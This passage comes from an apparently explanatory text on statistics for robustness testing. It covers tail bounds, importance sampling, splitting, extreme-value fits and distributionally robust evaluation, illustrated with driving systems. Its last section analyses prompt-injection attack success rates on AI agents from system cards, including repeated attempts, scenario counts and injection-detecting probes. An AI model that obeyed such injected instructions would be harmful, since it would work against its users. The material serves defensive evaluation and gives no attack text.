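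Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, reduce this caution by bounding the statistic on the next m inputs. The n observed costs divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If the next m costs come from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible set of counts across the intervals is equally likely. For example, after 200 runs, the chance that none of the next 500 costs exceeds the highest so far is 200/700, or 29 per cent. To bound any statistic, they simulate many such sets of counts, move each future cost to the top of its interval, compute the statistic, and take a high quantile of the results.

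In their experiments, each method adjusts a classifier so that its risk stays just below a target. With 200 runs for the adjustment and 500 for the check, the average gap between the target and the actual CVaR on photographs was 0.325 with the truncated band and 0.082 with the new method. The truncated band was more cautious than necessary, keeping the risk within the target in all 1,000 repetitions. Another method, which gets tighter bounds from a large-sample approximation, did so in only 84 per cent of them. The new method still needs a ceiling on the cost.

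### Importance sampling

No bound can tell a tester much about failures that the sample doesn't contain. If failures occur once in a million runs, the tester has to produce them more often than they would occur naturally, and then correct for having done so. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, the proposal, in which failures are more common, and gives each run a weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the input under D. The estimate of the expected cost is

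(1/N) · Σ C(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

This also covers failure probabilities, and the same weights inside the minimisation formula give an estimate of CVaR.

At ε = 0.02, design B fails on 1 input in 10,000. Suppose every failure happens in dense fog, which affects 1 landing in 1,000, and that a tenth of foggy landings fail. The tester simulates 1,000 landings, half of them in fog. Each foggy landing gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 landings fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate, with a relative error of about 14 per cent. Plain sampling would need over 500,000 landings for the same precision.

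Suppose the system also fails on 1 clear landing in 10,000, because of low sun. The true failure rate is then about 0.0002. In 95 per cent of runs, the 500 clear landings include no failure, and the estimate stays near 0.0001, half the true rate. In the remaining runs, one failure on a clear landing, with a weight of almost 2, raises the estimate to about 0.0021, about ten times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because the rare large overestimates balance the common underestimates. But a tester who runs it once will probably get an estimate that is too low, with a small standard error that makes it look precise.

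Innes and Ramamoorthy show how severe this can be in a test of automatic braking. A simulated car drives 15 metres behind another at 70 kilometres an hour until the front car brakes. Because simulated camera images differ too much from real ones, the researchers trained a small network to predict how often a real detector recognises a car, given its distance, its angle and how much of it is hidden. The simulator then draws each detection at random with the predicted probability. The test counts a crash whenever the rear car comes within 2 metres of the front one.

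Plain sampling produced no crash in 10,000 simulations. For importance sampling, Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a proposal in ten rounds of 100 simulations. After each round they picked the runs that came closest to a crash and adjusted the proposal to make such runs more likely. The trained proposal barely changed the detector's behavior at a safe distance and made it miss more often as the cars got close. Of the final 100 simulations, 52 ended in a crash, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, plain sampling would produce an average of one crash in about 200 trillion simulations.

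A crude proposal in which the detector misses half the time at any distance produced even more crashes, 77 in 100, but its estimate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Most of its crashes involved long strings of misses that would almost never occur in practice, so a few runs with relatively large weights determined the result. With 1,000 simulations the estimate rose to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴, still 29 orders of magnitude below the trained proposal's estimate. The standard error did not indicate the problem, since with 100 simulations it was 18 per cent of the estimate for the crude proposal and 76 per cent for the trained proposal.

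Even the trained proposal's estimate is probably far too low for a real car. The simulation draws the detections in successive frames independently, given the position, angle and visibility of the car ahead, but a real detector that misses an unusual vehicle in one frame will often miss it in the next twenty too. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their variables leave out influences such as weather and time of day. When a probability is a product of many small numbers, an error in the independence assumption matters far more than any sampling error.

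In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) use importance sampling on whole traffic scenes, making dangerous situations more frequent than in normal traffic and reweighting the results to correct for this. They estimated that the open-source driving system Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles in simulated city driving, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier paper on their simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware's planning software from about 6,000 simulated episodes, which took 936 hours.

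Crashes this frequent hardly require importance sampling, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10 per cent error, in about 33,000 miles. The method becomes valuable for a system as safe as a human driver, who by the 2025 estimate crashes 3 times per million miles, because plain simulation would then need about 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes.

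Importance weights correct for the difference between the proposal and the tester's model of normal traffic, but not for the difference between that model and real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how to reduce the second difference by adjusting the probability of each kind of human error until the simulated mix of crashes matches crash statistics. The method assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which is only roughly true, so the adjustment takes several rounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses sampling error by proposing an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs.

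### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good proposal distribution, which is hard to find when inputs have many dimensions. Multilevel splitting instead approaches failures in stages, using a score for how close a run came to failure, such as how near a car came to another road user. If a failure has probability one in a million, the tester can look for a level of the score that a tenth of runs reach, then a higher level that a tenth of those reach, and so on. The probabilities of six such steps multiply to 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the event at each step is easy to observe.

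Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply this to neural networks, choosing the levels as they go:

1. Draw N random inputs, run the network on all of them and sort the scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, or at the failure limit if that is lower.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs that reached the level.
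4. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
5. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. Then sort the new scores and continue from step 2 until the level reaches the failure limit.

Without the small changes in step 5, the sample would soon consist of duplicates of a few early survivors.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 required properties could fail and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172 and none for the rest. Plain sampling missed 8 of the 172, even with 10 billion samples per property. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per property, while a typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds.

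According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), the relative variance of splitting grows with log(1/p), while that of plain sampling grows with 1/p. This comparison ignores the runs needed for step 5. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 small changes to each, or 10 million runs of the network per level. For a probability of one in a million, splitting needs about 50 million runs, and plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same precision under ideal conditions. For one in a billion, splitting needs about 80 million runs and plain sampling about 120 billion. The saving rises from a factor of 4 to about 1,500, so splitting is most useful for very rare failures. Easy problems can need fewer changes per input. On the collision network, 100 gave nearly the same results as 1,000.

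Tens of millions of runs are feasible for a small network but not for a driving simulator, so Innes and Ramamoorthy rejected splitting. Norden and colleagues nevertheless used a version of splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated motorway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. They also trained a model on the failures they found, and this model can serve as a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

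Splitting fails when the score doesn't rise as inputs approach a failure. Design B's cost is either 0 or 10, so if the tester used it as the score, almost all inputs would tie at 0, with no intermediate level for the search to reach. The tester would have to find a graded score, and a software fault that appears without warning may not have one. If the system can fail in two ways, one gradual and one sudden, the survivors of the early levels will nearly all be near the gradual failure, and the estimate will leave out the sudden one. Norden and colleagues note that the number of samples, and how freely the small changes move them, limit which kinds of failure the method can find.

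Too few changes can also bias the estimate, because the copies stay close to their parents. Repeating the procedure shows the variance but not necessarily this bias, since every repetition may be biased in the same way. Webb and colleagues checked their estimates against plain sampling where failures were common enough, but the rarest failures can't be checked this way. They also had to add a stopping rule, because the search would otherwise never end for a network that can't fail. If the running estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and returns zero, which means only that the estimate was below that minimum.

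Newer versions avoid step 5 for simulations that unfold over time. The method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) saves the simulation's state whenever a run first reaches a level, and later starts new runs from that state with fresh random events. This suits traffic, where the other drivers' next moves are random, but it doesn't help if everything after the saved point is fixed. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out that efficiency still depends heavily on the choice of levels. For systems with several separate kinds of failure, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling.

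### Extrapolating from the highest costs

Importance sampling and splitting both need a source of new inputs, usually a simulator. A tester with a fixed dataset, such as the 12,452 data points that Deglurkar and colleagues used, can't ask for more of the dangerous ones. What remains is to extrapolate from the highest costs in the data, using extreme-value theory. For many common distributions, the costs above a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

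P(C > u + y) ≈ p_u · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here p_u is the observed share of costs above u, σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes p_u · e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means costs have an upper limit. The tester fits σ and ξ to the costs above u, then estimates the probability of a cost higher than any observed, without running more simulations. The same fit gives extreme quantiles, and CVaR if ξ is below 1.

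Suppose 623 of 12,452 position errors exceed 3 metres, by an average of 1 metre, and the tester wants the probability of an error above 10 metres. If the shape parameter ξ is 0, the probability is 46 in a million. But the standard error of ξ from 623 values is about 0.04, so any ξ between −0.08 and 0.08 fits the data reasonably well. With the average excess held at 1 metre, the probability ranges from 5 to 130 in a million over that interval. This 24-fold uncertainty grows further out in the tail. The choice of the threshold u adds more uncertainty, because the formula may not apply if u is too low, and few costs remain to fit if it is too high.

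A more basic risk is that the worst failures may have a different cause from the moderately bad results. If errors of 3 to 6 metres come from poor light and an error of 50 metres comes from a software fault, a fit to the smaller errors cannot predict the larger one.

Extrapolation can go badly wrong, as an early use of extreme-value theory on neural networks shows. In 2018, Weng and co-authors used the theory to estimate a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that could fool a classifier. Webb and colleagues report that this estimate was often higher than a known upper bound, so a perturbation smaller than the estimate had already fooled the classifier.

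A tester can catch some of these errors by fitting the tail to a random tenth of the data and checking whether the fit predicts the highest costs in the rest. This tests extrapolation to events about ten times rarer than the fitted sample could show. An estimate for events a thousand times rarer still depends on the assumption that the tail keeps its shape.

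## When the input distribution is itself uncertain

More runs give a better estimate of a statistic under D, but they don't help if the system will face a different distribution. The driving study's data come from Boston and Singapore. If the car is sold in Oslo, where snow and low sun are common, another million data points from Singapore won't show how well it drives in those conditions.

The perturbation p_ε covers part of this problem. Deglurkar and colleagues describe it as a shift of the input distribution caused by sensor errors, an adversary or a disturbance in the environment. But the shift is known, so p_ε doesn't cover uncertainty about how often each kind of input occurs before the shift.

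Distributionally robust evaluation deals with this doubt by replacing D with an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be the true one. The tester takes the largest expected cost over the set:

V(ε) = max over Q in the ambiguity set of E[C(f(p_ε(x)))], with x drawn from Q.

The system passes at ε if V(ε) is below c. V(ε) is the ordinary expected cost if the set contains only D, and the worst-case cost if the set contains every possible distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation, the corresponding method for making decisions, goes back to a 1958 paper on inventories by Herbert Scarf.

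### Changing how often inputs occur

One kind of ambiguity set contains distributions over the same inputs but with different probabilities. Suppose no input's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/α. The largest expected cost then comes from raising the most costly input's probability to the limit, then the next most costly input's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. All other inputs get probability zero.

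For the ten tracking errors used earlier, each image has probability 0.1. With α = 0.2, the limit is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the errors of 10 and 6 metres each get probability 0.5. The expected error is then 8 metres, which is also the CVaR at this α.

The two are always equal. For any number t and any distribution Q in the set,

E_Q[C] ≤ t + E_Q[max(C − t, 0)] ≤ t + (1/α) · E_D[max(C − t, 0)].

The first step holds because C − t is never more than max(C − t, 0), and the second because Q gives no input more than 1/α times its probability under D. By the minimisation formula, the lowest value of the right-hand side over all t is CVaR_α, so the expected cost under any Q in the set is at most CVaR_α. The procedure above reaches this bound because it puts all the probability on the worst share α of outcomes. Writing CVaR_α as the largest expected cost over the set is called its dual form.

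If the input probabilities can change by a factor of 2, design B's failures can become twice as common, so its largest expected cost is 0.1ε instead of 0.05ε. Its passing set then has size 0.5, the same as design A's, just as under CVaR at α = 0.5. Changing the probabilities doesn't affect A.

If any input can be up to twice as likely as it is under D, the failure probability can at most double, so keeping it within 5 per cent requires a limit of 2.5 per cent under D. A tester can also allow for doubt about D when measuring the tail. If inputs can be up to k times as likely, the largest possible CVaR_α equals the CVaR at α/k under D. With a factor of 2, a tester concerned with the worst 5 per cent of cases would therefore average the cost over the worst 2.5 per cent under D.

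### Concern for the tail or doubt about D

A result of 0.5 for design B can thus mean either that the tester cares about the worst half of outcomes or that the tester thinks some inputs could be twice as common as they are in the data. The arithmetic is the same, but what the tester should do next depends on which interpretation applies.

They differ first in how to choose α. A tester who doubts D should move the factor closer to 1 after learning more about the conditions of use, whereas a tester who cares about the tail has no reason to change α when more data arrive.

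The uncertainty is also often about how common a few conditions are, rather than about the probability of each input separately. In the earlier weather example, the mean cost is 0.32. If the only uncertainty is that foggy drives could be up to twice as common as assumed, the expected cost could be as high as 0.54. If any drive's probability could double, and all the costs come from failures on fewer than half of the drives, the expected cost could reach 0.64, twice the original mean. CVaR corresponds to 0.64, so it overstates the possible expected cost when only the weather is uncertain.

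The readings also give different results when the tester measures the size of the passing set. Suppose the tester examines brightness shifts from −50 to +50, and D is one of two distributions, one with many night landings and the other with many sunny ones. A tracker passes from −20 to +50 under the first and from −50 to +20 under the second. Whichever distribution is true, the tracker passes on 70 per cent of the range. But V(ε) uses the worse distribution at each ε separately, so it is below c only from −20 to +20, or 40 per cent of the range. A tester who believes there is one unknown D should compute the size under each candidate and report the smallest.

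Finally, reweighting multiplies each input's probability by a factor, so it can't raise a probability of zero. If the dataset contains no snow, neither reweighting it nor computing the CVaR of the sample can show what happens in snow.

### Moving the inputs

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one into the other. Brightening every photograph by 5 units gives a distribution at most 5 from the original, and so does brightening a tenth of them by 50. A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance r of D, so it can include distributions with inputs that have probability zero under D.

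The three photographs from the discussion of worst cases have position errors of 0, 0 and 1 metres when unchanged. Darkening or brightening them by 40 units can raise these errors to at most 2, 6 and 4 metres. If only those shifts are possible and r is 20, half of the total probability can move. The most damaging choice moves all of the second photograph's probability and half of the third's, which raises the mean error from 0.33 to 2.83 metres. Reweighting the unchanged photographs by a factor of 2 raises it only to 0.67 metres.

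This set contains every attack that moves each input by at most r, because such an attack also moves inputs by at most r on average. The largest expected cost over the set is therefore at least the adversarial risk for the same r and the same measure of distance. It can be higher, since an attacker can leave some inputs alone and move others further than r.

Computing the largest expected cost is much harder than reweighting, which needs only the costs the tester already has. For inputs outside the dataset, the tester must either run the system on them or bound how fast the cost can rise. If moving an input by one unit never adds more than L to its cost, the largest expected cost is at most the mean plus L × r. In the example, L is 6/40 and the bound is 3.33 metres. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) uses a penalty like this instead of searching over distributions.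 The bound is useless for a cost that jumps from 0 to 1, because a tiny movement across the jump makes L enormous.

Some testers may prefer to measure the distance between distributions of costs instead of inputs. The largest expected cost is then the mean plus r. With r = 0.1, design A passes up to ε = 4 and design B up to ε = 8, so B is still twice as robust as A. Reweighting by a factor of 5 would instead make A more than twice as robust as B. Readers therefore learn little from a report that calls a ranking "distributionally robust" unless it also specifies the ambiguity set.

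### Estimating the passing set

With a reweighting set, the tester estimates CVaR at each ε as before, with the same bias, and needs no new runs.

*Active learning for distributionally robust level-set estimation* (Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2021) gives a method for cases where a few numbers can describe each input. The method searches for product designs that meet a requirement with high enough probability under every distribution close to a reference distribution, rather than using expected cost. In a robustness test, ε takes the place of the design, and the requirement is that the cost stays below a failure limit.

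Inatsu, Iwazaki and Takeuchi fit one Gaussian process to the individual outputs, as the joint models for quantiles and CVaR do. Like CVaR, the largest failure probability generally isn't Gaussian, so they work with intervals. Inatsu (2025) notes in *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* that robustness measures generally aren't Gaussian.

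The earlier example has five equally likely inputs with cost intervals of 0–1, 1–2, 2–5, 3–4 and 6–12. With a failure limit of 4.5, the last input fails, the third is undecided and the others succeed. If the ambiguity set allows 5 per cent of the probability to move between any inputs, the largest failure probability is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 if the third input succeeds and 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 if it fails. If the tester allows a failure probability of up to 0.3, this ε is still undecided, and a run showing that the third input costs less than 4.5 would settle it.

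Each ε thus requires solving two small optimisation problems, one for each end of the range. These are linear programmes if the distance between distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and second-order cone programmes if it is the Euclidean distance. Standard solvers handle both quickly. The same approach works for expected cost, using the ends of the cost intervals in place of successes and failures. *Bounding Box-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures under Input Uncertainty* (2023) similarly extends bounds for a general risk measure to its worst case over candidate distributions.

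Choosing the next run takes far more computation. Like MILE, the method calculates how many more points would enter the set after each possible result, but here each result requires solving more optimisation problems. On a grid of 50 designs and 50 conditions, simulating 1,000 results for every candidate took an average of 138,506 seconds per step, or about 38 hours. Inatsu and colleagues reduced this to 71 seconds. They showed that all possible results fall into 51 ranges, and that the classification is the same throughout each range. They also skipped designs that would fail under the reference distribution alone, and ignored ranges with a probability below 1 in 10,000.

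The new rules for choosing runs did better than existing ones on benchmark functions. But in a simulated epidemic with an uncertain recovery rate, the original MILE, which ignores the ambiguity set, was one of the two best methods. A tester might therefore lose little by choosing runs with an ordinary rule and solving the optimisation problems only to classify each ε.

As in the earlier work by Iwazaki and colleagues, the paper's guarantee of correct classification doesn't cover its experiments. The theorem requires intervals of about 6.5 standard deviations on each side for 95 per cent confidence after 100 runs, but the epidemic experiment used 4 and set the margin of error to zero.

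### A trade between expected cost and sensitivity

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization is a Multi-Objective Problem*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) interpret the largest expected cost as the ordinary mean plus a penalty for ambiguity. For a small set of distributions, the penalty is roughly the size of the set (or its square root, for some sets) multiplied by the worst-case sensitivity, which is how fast the largest expected cost rises as the set starts to grow. Someone who minimises the largest expected cost is then accepting a higher mean in return for a lower sensitivity, and needn't believe that the worst distribution will occur.

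The sensitivity depends on the type of set. The last column applies the paper's formulas to the ten tracking errors.

| Ambiguity set | Sensitivity | Ten tracking errors |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the χ² divergence, half the average squared relative change in probability | √2 × standard deviation | 4.5 m |
| Limit on the total absolute change in probability | half the gap between highest and lowest cost | 5 m |
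| Limit on the factor by which a probability can rise | mean minus lowest cost | 2.4 m |
| Mixture of D and its worst fifth | CVaR minus mean | 5.6 m |

The figures aren't comparable across rows, because "size" means something different in each. But the formulas show which features of the cost distribution each set penalises, and choosing the wrong set can make a decision worse.

In one of the paper's examples, a shop buys stock at 2 per unit, sells it at 10, and loses a further 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high, so the largest losses come from running out. Ordering 24 units minimises the expected cost over 100 simulated demands. Using a χ² set raises the order to 44 and reduces the largest losses, whereas limiting the factor to 1.45 lowers the order to 18 and increases them. That limit corresponds to averaging over the worst 69 per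 cent of outcomes, which is far too broad to focus on rare shortages.

A tester measures a finished system and has no order to choose, but can still report the mean and the sensitivity separately. At ε = 4, design A has a mean of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0. Design B has a mean of 0.2 and, under a limit on the factor, a sensitivity of 0.2. B's largest expected cost therefore rises by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in the factor, and equals A's at a factor of 2.

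The approximation is reliable only for small sets. For the ten tracking errors at a factor of 5, it gives the mean plus four times the sensitivity, which is 12 metres. The correct value is 8 metres, and the largest error in the sample is less than 12.

### How ambiguity inflates a tail average

A modest ambiguity set can have a huge effect on a statistic that already looks at rare outcomes. Suppose the ambiguity set contains all distributions of costs within a Wasserstein distance of r. To raise CVaR_α as much as possible, it is best to leave ordinary outcomes alone and spend the whole allowance on the worst share α. Each of those costs then rises by r/α, so

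largest CVaR_α = CVaR_α + r/α.

For exponential costs with a mean of 1, a distance of 0.1 is only a tenth of the mean. The table compares this distance with reweighting by a factor of 2.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR under D | Largest CVaR, distance 0.1 | Largest CVaR, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 107.9 | 8.6 |

At α = 0.001, nearly all of the 107.9 comes from the ambiguity set rather than the system. The set adds the same 100 at every ε, so no system with non-negative costs could pass with a threshold of 100 or less.

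A χ² set has a similar effect on rare events. With a size of 0.1, it lets an event with probability 0.05 become about three times as likely, and one with probability one in a million about 450 times as likely. If the costs have a power-law tail and a finite variance, the largest CVaR in such a set grows roughly as the square of the ordinary CVaR as α shrinks, whereas for exponential costs it only approaches twice the ordinary CVaR. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, are worse for power-law tails because they always include distributions with an infinite mean.

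A tester who reweights a finite sample won't see that infinity, because no weights can raise the result above the highest sampled cost. The result will look reasonable but depend heavily on that one cost. For a tail statistic, a limit on the factor seems the safer choice, because it allows the same relative error however rare the event. Another option is to combine a divergence that penalises large increases in probability much more steeply with an extreme-value model of the tail.

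### How large the set should be

One common method makes the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with 95 per cent confidence, given the sample. Gotoh and colleagues object that nothing connects this percentage to good performance on new data. A more basic problem for a robustness test is that such a set covers only sampling error. It shrinks as the tester collects more data from Singapore, even though Oslo differs from Singapore as much as before.

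Another method is to try several set sizes and keep the one with the lowest average cost on held-out data. Gotoh and colleagues expect the result not to be robust enough, because the method ignores sensitivity. They recommend plotting the mean against the sensitivity for many sizes and choosing a point on the curve, though they accept that no point is right for everyone. In the shop example, a small χ² set reduces the sensitivity from 211 to 190 and the expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3.

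A tester can often justify a factor with records of how much conditions vary in practice. If 20 per cent of the test drives are in fog, and no city where the car will be sold has fog on more than 40 per cent of drives, a factor of 2 for fog is clearly justified. If no such records exist, the tester can report the factor at which the system stops passing. At ε = 4, design B passes until its failures become 2.5 times as common, and design A passes at any factor. The reader can then judge whether 2.5 is plausible. When costs can't be negative, the largest expected cost is at most the factor times the mean, so a published mean is enough to give a lower bound on the factor at which the system stops passing.

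The usual criticism of distributionally robust methods is that they are too cautious. The worst distribution in a set may make every difficult condition more common at once, even conditions that can't occur together, such as dense fog and glare from a low sun. Interpreting these methods as a trade-off between mean and sensitivity only partly answers this criticism, since a system can still fail the pass mark because of that distribution. Restricting the set to changes that could really happen, such as a different mix of weather, answers it better.

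Caution can also lead a tester to reject the better design when D is right. With a factor of 3, a tester at ε = 4 would pass design A and reject design B, whose largest expected cost is 0.6, even though B's expected cost under D is half of A's.

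## Choosing a statistic for tests of language models and agents

Testers of language models know even less about the true input distribution than testers of cars, because users can type anything and some want the model to misbehave. A robustness test still has the same parts. The inputs x are prompts for a language model and tasks for an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a database. The cost is usually 1 for a harmful or failed outcome and 0 otherwise. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of perturbation: deliberate attacks, infrastructure failures, changes in the operating environment and differently worded instructions.

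Most of these perturbations, such as rewording an instruction, have no natural scale for ε. Tool failure is an exception, because ε can be the probability of failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made an agent's tools fail with probability 0.2. They used only that value, but a tester could repeat this at other probabilities and measure a passing set. The number of attempts an attacker makes and the length of a task can also serve as ε.

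In the original test, Deglurkar and colleagues assume that the same input always gives the same output. But a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Rabanser and colleagues saw results vary between runs even after turning this randomness off where possible, and they point to causes such as rounding errors and server load.

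A tester can make the formula for S apply again by treating the random draws as part of x. But each prompt then has its own failure probability p, and a single average over prompts and draws doesn't show how p varies between prompts.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time on average, and an attacker picks a random prompt and sends it repeatedly. The table shows the chance that the attacker gets at least one harmful answer if the attempts are independent.

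| Attempts on one prompt | Every prompt fails 1% of the time | A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

In general, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − mean over prompts of (1 − p)^k.

For a given average failure rate, the average chance of at least one failure in k independent attempts at a prompt is highest when every prompt has the same failure rate, and lowest when each prompt either always fails or never does. If the average rate is 1 per cent, the chance after 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 63 per cent. This statistic is still a mean over prompts, but it averages the worst result in k attempts at each one, so it resembles adversarial risk with a limited search.

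If the attacker instead sends 100 different random prompts once each, every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in all three columns. The average is enough for someone who doesn't care which prompt works, but not for the owner of one agent that does one particular job. After the first success, the attacker in the middle column can also do much better than 1 per cent by reusing the prompt that worked.

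### Attack success in system cards

System cards are the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Many include tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only Anthropic showed how attack success rises with the number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score.

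Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well against several models. The last column below shows what the figure would be if every attempt were as likely to succeed as the first.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts at an equal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
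| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, all three models pass at one attempt and only Opus 5 passes at fifteen. All three are also below the equal-rate figure, so some combinations of scenario and attack must be weaker than others. Comparisons between developers need some care, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

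The gap grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rate would be 38 per cent after ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported figure, but 99 per cent after a hundred.

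Another test in Anthropic's card completely separates the two statistics. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks incoming text for injected instructions.

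| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Against Opus 4.8 with thinking, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts in 17 of the 40 scenarios and succeeded in about 12 per cent of attempts in the other 23. If the model had been equally weak everywhere, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario. Opus 5 with thinking is about 13 times as robust as Opus 4.8 when measured by attempts, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by less than half.

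With probes, the two statistics rank Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differently. Sonnet 5 allowed about 7 successes in 8,000 attempts, half as many as Opus 5, but across one more scenario. These counts are too small to establish which model is safer, but they show that the choice of statistic affects real comparisons as well as invented ones.

Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers don't usually know their target so well, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices them. The figure for 200 attempts is therefore probably too pessimistic for a monitored system, but it may be about right for an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy.

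Averaging over different kinds of work hides even more. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding test of 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt (57.1 per cent with safeguards). The mean of 0 and 17.8 per cent is 8.9 per cent, which is too high for coding and too low for computer use.

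OpenAI's averages for its three GPT-5.6 models are 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which makes Luna look safest. The ranking reverses on the benchmark in Anthropic's card, where the attack success rates after 15 attempts are 20.0 per cent for Sol, 30.4 for Terra and 43.9 for Luna. The number of attempts could explain the reversal, but so could the different attacks and scenarios, and we can't tell which from the published figures. TechRepublic also cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. That probability depends on how often attackers try, which no laboratory test measures.

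### Repeating and rewording a task

The same arithmetic applies when the user wants success. Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 80 per cent. The first has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on each try, while the second always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks and never the others. On a random task, the first agent succeeds five times in a row with probability 33 per cent and the second with probability 80 per cent. If the user needs only one success in five tries, and can recognise it, the first agent is almost certain to succeed and the second still has an 80 per cent chance.

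Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks, five times per task, partly to tell such agents apart. They measure consistency as the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on the task. If calculated from true success rates, the score would be 0.36 for the first agent and 1 for the second. But with only five runs per task, chance variation in p̂ raises the first agent's score to 0.49 on average, so an inconsistent agent looks more consistent than it is.

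They also gave each task in five other wordings. Their robustness score is the success rate on the reworded tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Because the score compares two means, it stays at 1 if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed. Dividing by the original rate can also favour a weak agent. An agent that drops from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.9, while one that stays at 40 per cent scores 1 despite solving about half as many reworded tasks.

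Most of the models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, but they differed considerably in how well they handled rewording. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and how well the agents predicted their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. That result depends on weighting the three parts equally, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective choice.

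### Time horizons

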